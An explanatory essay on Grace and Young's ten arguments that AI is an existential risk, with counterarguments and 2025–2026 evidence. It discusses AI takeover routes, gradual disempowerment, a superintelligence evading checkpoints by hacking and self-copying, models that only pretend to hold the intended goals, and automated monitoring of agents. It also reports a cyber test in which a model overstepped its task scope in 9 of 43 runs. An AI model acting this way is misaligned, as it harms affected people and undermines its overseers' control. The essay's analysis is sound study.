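# Katja Grace and Nathan Young's "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk"

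## What the post is and how it was put together

Katja Grace and Nathan Young published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the AI Impacts blog on 13 August 2024. The post gives, in a few lines each, ten arguments that artificial intelligence could end humanity or permanently end human control over the future. It is a snapshot of a page on the AI Impacts Wiki, where nine of the ten arguments also have their own longer pages. Grace and Young cross-posted it to LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, and to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion board.

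AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely effects of human-level AI, especially the long-term ones. It writes for AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers about questions such as when human-level AI will arrive and how much warning people will have. The group is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts and is its lead researcher. Her background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, and Time magazine has listed her among the hundred most influential people in AI.

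Young came to the project from forecasting. The host of the Consistently Candid podcast episode *Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation* billed him as a forecaster, software developer and "tentative AI optimist" with a P(doom), or estimated probability of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, of 2–9%. The wiki pages credit Grace as the primary author and Josh Hart as a third author.

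### Three terms

The post copies AI Impacts' wiki page *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, where the risk is that AI causes human extinction or drastically limits human influence over the long-run future. A world in which everybody lives comfortably but nobody can change its course any more would also count. This condition is usually called disempowerment.

An agent is an AI system that pursues goals on its own. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, the longest of the related wiki pages, more exactly defines a goal-directed system as one that systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. The definition is deliberately weak. It does not require perfectly consistent preferences, which people lack too. In the Allais paradox, for instance, people choose between gambles in ways that no single consistent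 ranking of outcomes can explain, yet they still bring about roughly what they want.

A non-aligned agent is one whose goals conflict with human welfare or values, whether or not it is malicious. One example on the same page is an advanced system whose sole objective is to increase a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time while it gathers money and power, with no regard for ethics beyond obeying laws that it would still lose too much by breaking.

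### From a list of holes to a list of arguments

The list had at least two years of preparation behind it. In August 2022 AI Impacts published a bibliography, *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022). At the end of that month Grace published a long post, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), about the gaps she saw in the standard argument about superhuman AI with bad goals. She described the post as a way of trying out arguments on readers, in preparation for AI Impacts pages that would set arguments and counterarguments side by side.

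By 18 June 2024 those pages were a rough draft, which survives as an earlier version of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. It has eleven arguments and a notice at the top that it contains no evidence from opinion. The first argument is about "competent malign agents", a phrase similar to the title of an older page on the wiki, *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*. By August "malign" had become "non-aligned", which fits the reasoning better because a system that maximises revenue has no ill will towards anyone.

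The list also went from eleven arguments to ten between June and August. The June draft has separate entries for technologies that would let small groups destroy the world, lone actors who would no longer need many helpers, and catastrophic accidents with powerful technology. The published list replaces these three with one, "catastrophic tools", which covers how fast dangerous technologies arrive and how many people can get them, and mostly leaves out accidents. It adds expert opinion as the tenth argument.

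Around the time of the June draft, Young wrote in a public post, *Request for AI risk quotes*, that he, Grace and Hart were struggling to find proponents of five arguments: loss of control via speed, loss of control via inferiority, destructive multi-agent dynamics, large impacts and black boxes. He also wanted a good quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for the argument about competent agents. Young was confident that Yudkowsky believed it but could not find him saying so in under 250 words.

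The list published after the search has three names for loss of control via inferiority, one each for speed, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts, and none for powerful black boxes.

The lack of a quoted supporter is little evidence that an argument is weak or that Grace and Young padded the list. Even for the best-known argument, a short, usable quotation from Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, was hard to find, so quotability is a poor measure of how widely people hold a view. The request does show that the list is partly a reconstruction. For about half of the entries, Grace and Young were spelling out a thought that they had met, or could see the sense of, without a standard text to summarise.

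### The format

Each entry opens with a picture and a caption that carries an analogy: an orangutan with a stick, the coronation of the child king Henry VI, a game of Tetris that speeds up until the player loses. (Expert opinion has a graph of survey answers instead.) Then come the premises, numbered in every entry but the last, and after them one to three "selected counterarguments". The ten arguments are these:

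1. Competent non-aligned agents: capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones.
2. Second species: AI does to humans what humans did to other animals.
3. Loss of control via inferiority: people hand their decisions to better decision-makers.
4. Loss of control via speed: events move too fast for human choice.
5. Human non-alignment: AI lets some people build a future that others would find terrible.
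6. Catastrophic tools: AI hastens and spreads other dangerous technologies.
7. Powerful black boxes: developers do not understand the mechanisms of what they build.
8. Multi-agent dynamics: AI intensifies harmful competition.
9. Large impacts: very large changes bring large risks.
10. Expert opinion: informed groups give catastrophe a real probability.

Readers could then vote on whether they found the argument compelling. Substack, which hosts the blog, does not run polls on cross-posts, so readers there had to vote on AI Impacts' own copy. LessWrong had a separate poll with four answers, and Grace and Young sent EA Forum readers to it. AI Impacts also tried the arguments on about 570 Americans in a survey that Grace wrote up as *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

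### The named people and the 80%

For eight of the ten arguments, the post lists people who have "favorably discussed" it, with a link to what they said. It makes twenty such attributions to thirteen people. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, appear three times each.

In a footnote qualifying these attributions, Young gives an 80% probability that each person would have endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation. He adds that a person may endorse an argument and still think another one is stronger or more complete. The figure is his own estimate, and the post does not report that anyone asked the people quoted. If the estimate is right on average, about sixteen of the twenty attributions are correct, but readers cannot tell which ones.

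The wording was also unsettled. Two days after the post, the wiki page described the same people as ones who "probably endorse" the arguments, which is a much stronger claim than that they discussed them favourably. The page also gave the 80% two meanings. One concerns what the person believed when they spoke, and the other is the chance that the person will agree that their quotation applies to the argument, which could be checked by asking them.

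The quotations for competent non-aligned agents, which AI Impacts prints in full, show why Young allowed himself some leeway. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes what he calls a stereotypical bad case. Ajeya Cotra, who also researches AI risk, writes of a "possibility" that AI systems may pursue their own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily" be rapid extinction. All three take the danger seriously, but the premises on the list are worded with "will" where they use "may" and "could". Yudkowsky's quotation, which the authors eventually found, is the least hedged of the four. In it, competent AI successfully steers the world toward outcomes that people do not want.

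The thirteen are also not a sample of expert opinion at large. Grace is one of them, Christiano is a past contributor to AI Impacts, and Yudkowsky founded the institute that houses it. Their names are much more useful for finding longer versions of each argument than for judging how much support it has.

### Ten arguments, fewer than ten risks

In a second footnote, which matters more for how to read the whole post, Grace and Young warn that although each argument is meant as a different line of reasoning, the arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts.

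Suppose that ten separate events each have an independent 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of escaping all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If there is only one such event, and ten people describe it in ten different ways, the chance is still 1%.

The list lies somewhere between these extremes. AI Impacts' overview page from July 2024, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, hints at where, because it sorts the arguments by the scenario they lead to. It puts four of the ten published arguments under one scenario, in which malign AI agents control the future: the argument about such agents, the second species argument and the two about loss of control. The other three scenarios are that AI empowers bad human actors, that people misdirect AI and cause destruction nobody wanted, and that competition turns destructive.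 The page treats large impacts and expert opinion as general evidence that isn't tied to any one scenario. If, for illustration, the four scenarios were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 3.9%. A reader who adds up the ten arguments as if they were ten dangers could be out by a factor of two or more on this grouping alone.

The same problem arises for anyone who updates on the arguments one by one. When readers of the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* were discussing better poll questions, one option was to ask for a likelihood ratio, meaning the factor by which an argument should multiply the odds of catastrophe. A commenter objected that the ratios are not independent of one another. For example, a reader might start at odds of 1 to 99 and meet two arguments that would each double the odds on its own. The reader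 should end at 4 to 99 if the arguments are independent, but at 2 to 99 if the second only restates the first.

Overlapping arguments still have value, though, because they can fail for different reasons. Someone who doubts that AI systems will have goals of their own has an answer to the argument from competent non-aligned agents. That doubt is a much weaker objection to the argument from loss of control via inferiority, in which people hand over decisions because machines decide better. Even when two arguments describe the same danger, having both can make belief in it less dependent on a single premise.

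### How far each argument goes

The post's title suggests ten routes to one conclusion. The conclusions in fact differ a good deal in strength.

The second species argument has the boldest conclusion, "AI will dominate humans", with no qualification. The argument from competent non-aligned agents has a conclusion nearly as bold, that AIs will primarily control the future and direct it against human welfare or values. In the June draft, AI Impacts had claimed only "some chance" of this. The longer wiki page is also more cautious than the list. The argument there explicitly assumes that humanity builds superhuman AI and that nobody takes further special action against the risk, and concludes that a catastrophe is then likely "by default". AI Impacts calls this argument "suggestive but not watertight" and the probability of its conclusion only "non-negligible". The word "will" in the short version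 is best read as shorthand for a more qualified claim.

In both arguments about loss of control, the conclusion is that the future will probably be bad. The conclusion of the catastrophic tools argument is the one in the title, that AI development poses an existential risk, which could be true even if the probability of catastrophe is quite small. The conclusion of the powerful black boxes argument is that the consequences "may" be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.

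The conclusion of the human non-alignment argument also uses the word "may", and the argument fits the definition of existential risk less neatly than the others. In its scenario, some people get exactly the future they want, so humanity as a whole keeps its influence even though most people lose theirs. Whether this counts as an existential risk depends on whose influence the definition refers to.

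Two entries stop before any conclusion. In multi-agent dynamics, Grace and Young state that competition can produce outcomes bad for everyone and that AI will intensify the relevant competitions. In large impacts, they state that AI will have very large impacts and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The reader has to supply the long step from there to extinction or permanent disempowerment, since many fierce competitions and large changes have threatened neither. Expert opinion leaves a smaller gap. Grace and Young report that median members of the relevant groups frequently give something like 0.4% to 5% to extinction or similar disempowerment, but the reader still has to decide how far to defer to them.

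## Four arguments that people lose control to AI systems

The first four arguments all end with AI systems, rather than people, deciding the long-run future. In the arguments about competent non-aligned agents and a second species, more capable systems prevail over people. In the two about loss of control, people hand over their decisions or cannot make them fast enough, and the systems need not have hostile goals.

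In 2024 an AI researcher and self-described "mild-AI-worrier" answered the list point by point on LessWrong, in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. The researcher argues that existential risk from AI is "absolutely real" but far enough off that developers should carry on with both capabilities and safety. There is now much more evidence about that timing than there was when the reply appeared.

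### Competent non-aligned agents

The premises on the list are that people will build agents, will not work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and will make them competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals. In the longer version, AI Impacts argues that some superhuman systems will be goal-directed, that their goals will be bad, and that they will prevail.

Goal-directed systems are likely because they are economically valuable. A system that can plan how to reach an objective saves its owner from having to do the planning. Training may also produce such systems by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences may have reason to make them more consistent, which would strengthen whatever goals it has.

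The case for expecting AI systems to have bad goals starts from the fact that nobody has a full description of any person's goals, or a practical way to produce one. Harmful goals, such as maximising one company's revenue, are easy to state and profitable for a while. Machine learning may also give a system different goals from the ones its developers trained it on. Goals that look unrelated can clash too. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people would compete once energy ran short. Even if developers could choose goals perfectly, different developers would choose different ones, and the safest systems might not be the cheapest or the most widely used.

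AI Impacts describes two ways such systems could prevail. A single system might destroy humanity quickly, using technologies it was intelligent enough to design. Or many systems might slowly accumulate power and resources because they are better than people at getting them. The slow route matters because it does not require a sudden explosion of intelligence, which many critics doubt will happen.

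The best objection to the first step concerns weak agency. Horses are useful and have goals of a sort, but they do not zealously optimise anything, and a horse that did would plausibly be worth less. Grace's 2022 post gives the theory behind this example. Almost any goal becomes dangerous in a utility maximiser, a system that always picks whatever scores highest on a fixed measure, because nearly everything in the universe could help to raise the score. But perfect maximisation is computationally intractable, so real systems fall somewhere on a spectrum of agency. A thermostat is at one end, and a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is far towards the other. Customers who want to avoid surprises have a reason to choose systems in the middle.

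A commenter on Grace's post disagreed, arguing that competition favours more zealous systems, because one that tries to accumulate money will earn more than one that tries to behave like a human investor. Both pressures are real, and which is stronger is an empirical question. The existence of agents is no longer in dispute, though, and the ten-point reply concedes it outright.

On the second step, Grace points out that human values occupy a region rather than a single point. If an AI system's goals fell inside that region, a future under its control would be no worse in expectation than one under the control of other people. A larger region around it contains goals that laws and other incentives can keep in check. She also suspects that training may leave only a small gap between an AI system's goals and human values, since image generators learned what faces look like well enough that they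 almost never leave off the nose.

However, as another of Grace's commenters noted, it is much harder to test whether a system has learned values than whether it has learned faces. Grace allows that if training produced a system that only pretended to have the intended goals, its actual goals could be arbitrarily far from them. One LessWrong reader objected that language models already have a sophisticated understanding of human motives, but a system can represent what people want very accurately and still pursue something else.

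A test in 2026 shows a mild version of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Overstepping the limits of a task is very different from having a lasting goal hostile to people, but this highly capable agent did so in about a fifth of the runs, even though its developer was trying to prevent such behaviour.

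The third step depends on how large an advantage AI systems could have. One objection is that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. For example, no machine can play tic-tac-toe better than a careful person, and forks are already about as good as they can be. This objection is weaker for struggles for power, which matter most here. They are competitive, and Grace notes that being better than one's opponent always helps in competitive tasks.

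A better objection is that AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. One answer, again from a commenter, is that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person working with one. That follows only if the person contributes nothing that the AI lacks. People also have property, legal rights and the trust of other people, and Grace sees no reason to assume that intelligence eventually outweighs all of these.

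The argument therefore depends mostly on its second step. If the goals were good, competent agents would be welcome. Neither side has answered how bad the goals would have to be, or how many systems would have to have them. At the end of her 2022 post, Grace thought the risk was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### The corporations objection

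Grace's hardest test for the argument is to replace "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare and can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to end humanity. The comparison was made before the list was written. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small but described corporations as artificial intelligent agents that already exist among people.

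One reader of the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' list rejected the objection's starting point, arguing that some corporations could obviously pose an existential risk if left unchecked. Another reader asked what probability of doom that implied. The first declined to give a number but offered examples, including Exxon's suppression of its own climate research, leaded petrol, and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed 3,787 people. These cases show that companies will do great harm for profit, but not how that harm could lead to extinction, and the reader admitted to having no exact mechanism.

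Someone asked whether the checks on corporations would also work on AI. The reader hoped so, but observed that multinationals already hire teams of accountants to find gaps in tax law. An organisation with ready access to general intelligence could put far more effort into finding gaps in the rules that governed it.

Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains in more detail how corporations differ from advanced AI systems. Corporations are superhuman only at work that divides well among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would have done little better than its best player. Corporations do not think faster than their employees, cannot copy the best ones, and rarely improve the way they think. Their executives personally face prison and public disgrace, and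 their employees would resist a plan that killed everyone. An advanced AI system might have none of these limits.

This reply meets Grace's demand that the argument mention whatever makes AI different, but it compares corporations with a hypothetical maximiser that runs much faster than people and coordinates perfectly with its copies. An AI system with only a modest advantage would be more like a corporation, and the objection would still apply to it. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies instead that the fair comparison is with states, the most powerful human organisations. States have built nuclear arsenals, so that comparison is much less reassuring.

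### The second species argument

One argument is that people dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a new "species" with abilities superior to human abilities would dominate people, and AI will be that species. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The most effective version is Bostrom's, which AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes. He asks why the chimpanzees never flicked the off switch on humanity, and answers that people anticipate threats and plan around them, which a superintelligent system would do even better.

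The list includes the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. This rules out a general law that the more intelligent species wins. It doesn't explain away humans' dominance over other species, but it leaves the argument with only that precedent to generalise from.

A deeper objection is that people's abilities depend on their culture as well as their intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge and tools that people accumulated between Alice's time and his. So we should not expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician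 John von Neumann working on it.

Even so, Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. If she is right, the culture objection changes how AI would come to dominate, and probably how fast, but doesn't remove the danger. The list partly accounts for the objection by including "coordination abilities" in the first premise, while the wiki page includes only cognitive abilities.

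The argument gives no motive for AI systems to take control. The reply in the ten-point list is that natural selection gave humans their drive to survive and reproduce, and AI systems need not share it. Supporters often add a motive. Ngo writes of AIs that "don't want to obey us", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote of two species that both want to be dominant. AI Impacts quotes Altman on the wiki page but not on the list. With a motive added, the argument becomes a short form of the one about non-aligned agents.

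This is why Carlsmith calls it an intuition pump, a philosopher's term for a story that makes a conclusion feel right without proving it. He says the logic is "very far from airtight", and he uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. The comparison with chimpanzees vividly illustrates how precarious it is to be the less capable party, but it gives no information about what the more capable party will do.

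### Loss of control via inferiority

One argument is that AI systems will become much better at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions to them, lose control of the future and probably get a bad one. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* adds that the systems may manipulate the situation to acquire decisions nobody gave them.

The list uses the image of a child king, while Cotra's quotation describes an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult allies and must hire someone to run it. Any applicant can seem reasonable in an interview, so the child cannot tell who has his interests at heart, and he has little control over the company he owns. Unlike him, people may never become capable enough to take over from the AI systems that manage their affairs.

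Software has been far better than people at many tasks for decades, and its users have mostly gained power from it. The ten-point reply contains the related objection that nobody controls the future even now. It calls humanity a "weird mess of conflicting incentives" and suggests that well-designed AI might help people steer the future.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest answer to both in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Past software automated narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know when it is needed, and AI can increasingly do both. As for nobody being in control, they argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well without anyone steering them because people influence them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because nothing works without human labour and thought. Consumer spending makes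 up around 70% of US GDP, and by their figures labour's share had stayed at around 60% for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because others need their work.

If AI does the work, people lose their implicit influence and their explicit influence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that don't keep people in charge outcompete those that do, then use their growing wealth to shape the rules. A commenter on the ten-point reply gave a small-scale example in which a chief executive overrules an AI adviser and turns out to be wrong, so the shareholders trust the adviser more the next time.

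This account is also relevant to the debate about corporations. In Arbital's comparison, corporations are tolerable largely because they consist of people, who have consciences and can go to prison. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace those people. That would also weaken the list's other counterargument, that people can make AI systems compete for their business as companies do, because customers need an income and some way to judge what they are buying.

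The premise most open to doubt is that giving AI systems most decisions means losing control. An owner who can dismiss a manager keeps control even if the manager makes almost all the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might gradually lose the power to dismiss AI systems, but they cannot show how much of it people would lose before they reacted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment or political revolt could well interrupt that progress.

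The last premise is that a future outside human control would be bad. This is easier to accept if people can't afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them than if people stay rich but lose their say. Kulveit and colleagues count even the second outcome as an enormous loss of human potential.

### Loss of control via speed

In *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, AI Impacts argues that AI may change technology and society too quickly for people to make meaningful choices. It compares this to a driver who has perfect brakes but no time to react. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and correct course, and to prepare for problems that have not yet appeared.

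"Speed" has several meanings here. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, which is a case of human inferiority. New AI systems may also arrive faster than earlier technologies did, produce other inventions faster, or transform society faster. Few people would deny that faster change is harder to manage, but it is doubtful that the pace could leave people with almost no choice.

The only supporting quotation is from Carlsmith, who is writing about warning shots, meaning early failures that alert people to a danger. If little time passes between the first serious warning shots and the arrival of highly capable agents, researchers and governments will have less chance to learn from them. That is a good reason to worry about rapid progress, but it concerns the time available to prevent one kind of disaster and doesn't imply that human choice stops mattering in general.

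According to the ten-point reply, speed is a spectrum, and only the extreme end is really dangerous. Whatever the speed, people choose the future by designing the AI. AI can also speed up human responses. For example, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, reports that an automated system checks Anthropic's AI agents before they act. That system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Each week, another system flags around 100,000 transcripts after the agents have acted, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

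No human team could do this checking unaided, so the objection has some merit. But people see roughly one in 2,000 of the transcripts that a machine has already picked out. They still set the rules, but whether that gives them meaningful control depends on how well the machine selects transcripts.

### Is the danger distant?

The researcher who wrote the ten-point reply agreed completely with the argument about agents in principle but disputed its timing, saying that AI was "nowhere near" the necessary capabilities and unlikely to reach them in the foreseeable future "with the current paradigms". A commenter asked whether "foreseeable" meant three years or a thousand, and noted how much the field had changed in the previous six years. The researcher told another critic that people in the 1950s could have made the same case for a pause.

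In the 1950s, however, computers were not doing the research. By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). IT之家 reported that the share had been under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models studied how the work was done and rated how automated it was. These ratings could easily be off, but hardly by enough to explain such a large rise in six months.

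Progress in the underlying models has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on the log-perplexity of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

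It is less clear that this pace will last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once, which would make the jump a one-off catch-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on its other metrics, but not on a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Even if the trend slowed, the danger would not be remote. One entry in METR's *Notes* describes a simple model from February 2026 that forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032.

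The ten-point reply has held up better on present danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators, who had seen a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can check little of this. The review was part of a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted from that study most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

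So the danger was still in the future two years after the reply, though it may be closer than the reply suggested. The advice to continue working on capabilities and safety together is sound only if safety keeps pace, which would be hard if capabilities jumped. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

A distant danger might also leave people many chances to stop it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this as the "checkpoints" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and they could intervene at each point.

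Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, since it could acquire money, hack into weapons systems and spread backups of itself. Their reasoning holds almost by definition for a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but much less for the weaker systems that would come before it. Gradual disempowerment raises a different difficulty, because automating an economy takes thousands of separate business decisions, and none of them need look like a checkpoint to the person making it.

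Swoboda and colleagues find the choice not to build such a system more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to hold back. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that perplexity could inform shared safety standards. Laboratories would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer offered to collaborate but doubted the measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning, such as how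 to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore stay within such a limit while its systems became much more capable.

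## Six arguments from misuse, competition, poor understanding, scale and expert opinion

None of the other six arguments requires AI systems to have goals of their own. A reply, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, objects that four of them (human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts) would apply to any powerful technology, so they give no special reason to worry about AI. Grace and Young list the same objection as a counterargument to human non-alignment.

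An argument can apply to other technologies and still be sound. The catastrophic tools argument fits nuclear physics very well, and nuclear weapons are dangerous. But much of the same reasoning applies to engines, electricity and computers, and people have accepted those and are mostly better off for it. To answer the objection, a supporter has to identify something AI does that earlier technologies did not do, or did far less.

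### Human non-alignment

People who agree about what to do today may want very different things once they have much more power, and AI may give some of them that power. AI Impacts' list gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who support the same policies now. With arbitrary power, the utilitarian might replace the world with efficient pleasure-producing machines, the ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might fill it with magnificent churches. Each might consider the other two futures a radical loss.

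AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on why agreement now is a poor guide to agreement in more extreme cases. Every moral theory has to fit the same familiar judgments, such as that stealing from the poor is bad, so the theories agree about those but disagree about less familiar cases. The same page includes Carlsmith's example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. They think alike and belong to the same blogging communities, but at the extreme the classical utilitarians want universal bliss and the negative utilitarians want nothing to exist.

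That is evidence against the list's other counterargument, that human values might turn out to be similar after extensive reflection, since both groups have reflected a great deal. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because most people have no single principle they would apply to the whole universe.

People might not have to agree. A reader of the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' list suggested that many would be satisfied with a small region of the universe. They could band together against anyone who wanted everything, and this arrangement might be stable. Someone replied that the side that wants to win always beats the side that wants to be left alone. A sarcastic response objected that no single nation has spent the nuclear age conquering every rival that could threaten it.

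No nuclear power has done that, but deterrence depends on more than one country having the weapons. The ten-point reply likewise argues that the world would probably be worse off if only one country had them. The researcher who wrote it therefore tended to favour open-source AI, at least with the capabilities of 2024. But giving powerful AI to everybody is the danger described in the catastrophic tools argument.

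The list's version of the argument does not adequately answer the objection that it would apply to any powerful technology. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* includes the missing premise in a passage about unpopular projects. Large projects have always needed many people's labour, so projects that most people would refuse to work on have been at a disadvantage. AI could remove that disadvantage. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. A coup carried out mostly by AI systems would not face that check, whereas earlier technologies made soldiers more effective but still required them.

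Forecasters have estimated the chance of a milder version of this. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expected little change. Countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, so this would be an existential risk only if the new rulers could not be removed.

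### Catastrophic tools

This argument is that AI could help people invent other dangerous technologies sooner and give more people access to them. The objection that the same is true of any powerful technology works much better against the claim about earlier invention than against the claim about wider access.

People can already foresee dangers from engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology, and there are probably others. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. A surge of AI-driven research might quickly produce several such ideas. But if AI speeds up research in general, it should also speed up work on vaccines and other defences, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The ten-point reply adds that if people cannot handle "Nukes 2.0" developed through AI, they probably could not handle them if humans developed them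 either.

The objection would succeed if defence required only inventions, but it also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. Optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. So the objection does not remove the danger of faster invention, but it does show that the danger depends on how much more AI speeds up research than earlier aids did, and on how far defences lag behind.

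Wider access is a more distinctive danger. The atomic bomb stayed with states because building it took an effort the size of the Manhattan Project. A weapon that a few people could make with an AI system's help could spread much more widely, and would be especially dangerous if AI gave nobody else a matching defence. Suppose each holder of a world-ending weapon has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of using it in a given year. The chance of use that year is about 0.01% with ten holders and about 63% with 100,000. This is also the best reply to the list's counterargument that developing a catastrophic technology does not make its use highly likely. That may be true when a few cautious governments have the technology, but not when thousands of people do.

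The list's other counterargument is that extinction-level technologies may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. One LessWrong reader thought it was bad practice to include such a weak objection, since AI can already predict protein structures. But predicting protein structures is a long way from making a weapon that could kill everyone.

The evidence in 2024 was modest. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes among discussions of the argument, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio reports no clear sign that the systems of the time helped people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did, but says future large-scale threats are hard to rule out. His assessment is no longer reliable for the most advanced models. By spring 2026 Anthropic had voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos, and some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute survey took this as evidence that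 dangerous capabilities had arrived. In June the US government temporarily suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

The argument is easier to test on cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The survey's median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, and many respondents cited AI-enabled deception. These forecasts support the premise that AI spreads harmful tools, but fraud does not threaten humanity's survival. The feasibility objection therefore still counts against the argument's conclusion, though less against its premises.

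### Multi-agent dynamics

Competition can force people into outcomes that none of them wants. In an example from AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a company would like to use a safer pesticide, but it costs more. If the company switches, it loses business to a competitor that uses the dangerous one, and nobody is better off. AI could make this worse by finding pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace to the company. In a similar example about wages, some employers can treat workers better than they have to because shoppers do not compare prices very carefully. If shoppers had AI tools that always found the lowest price, those employers could no longer do this.

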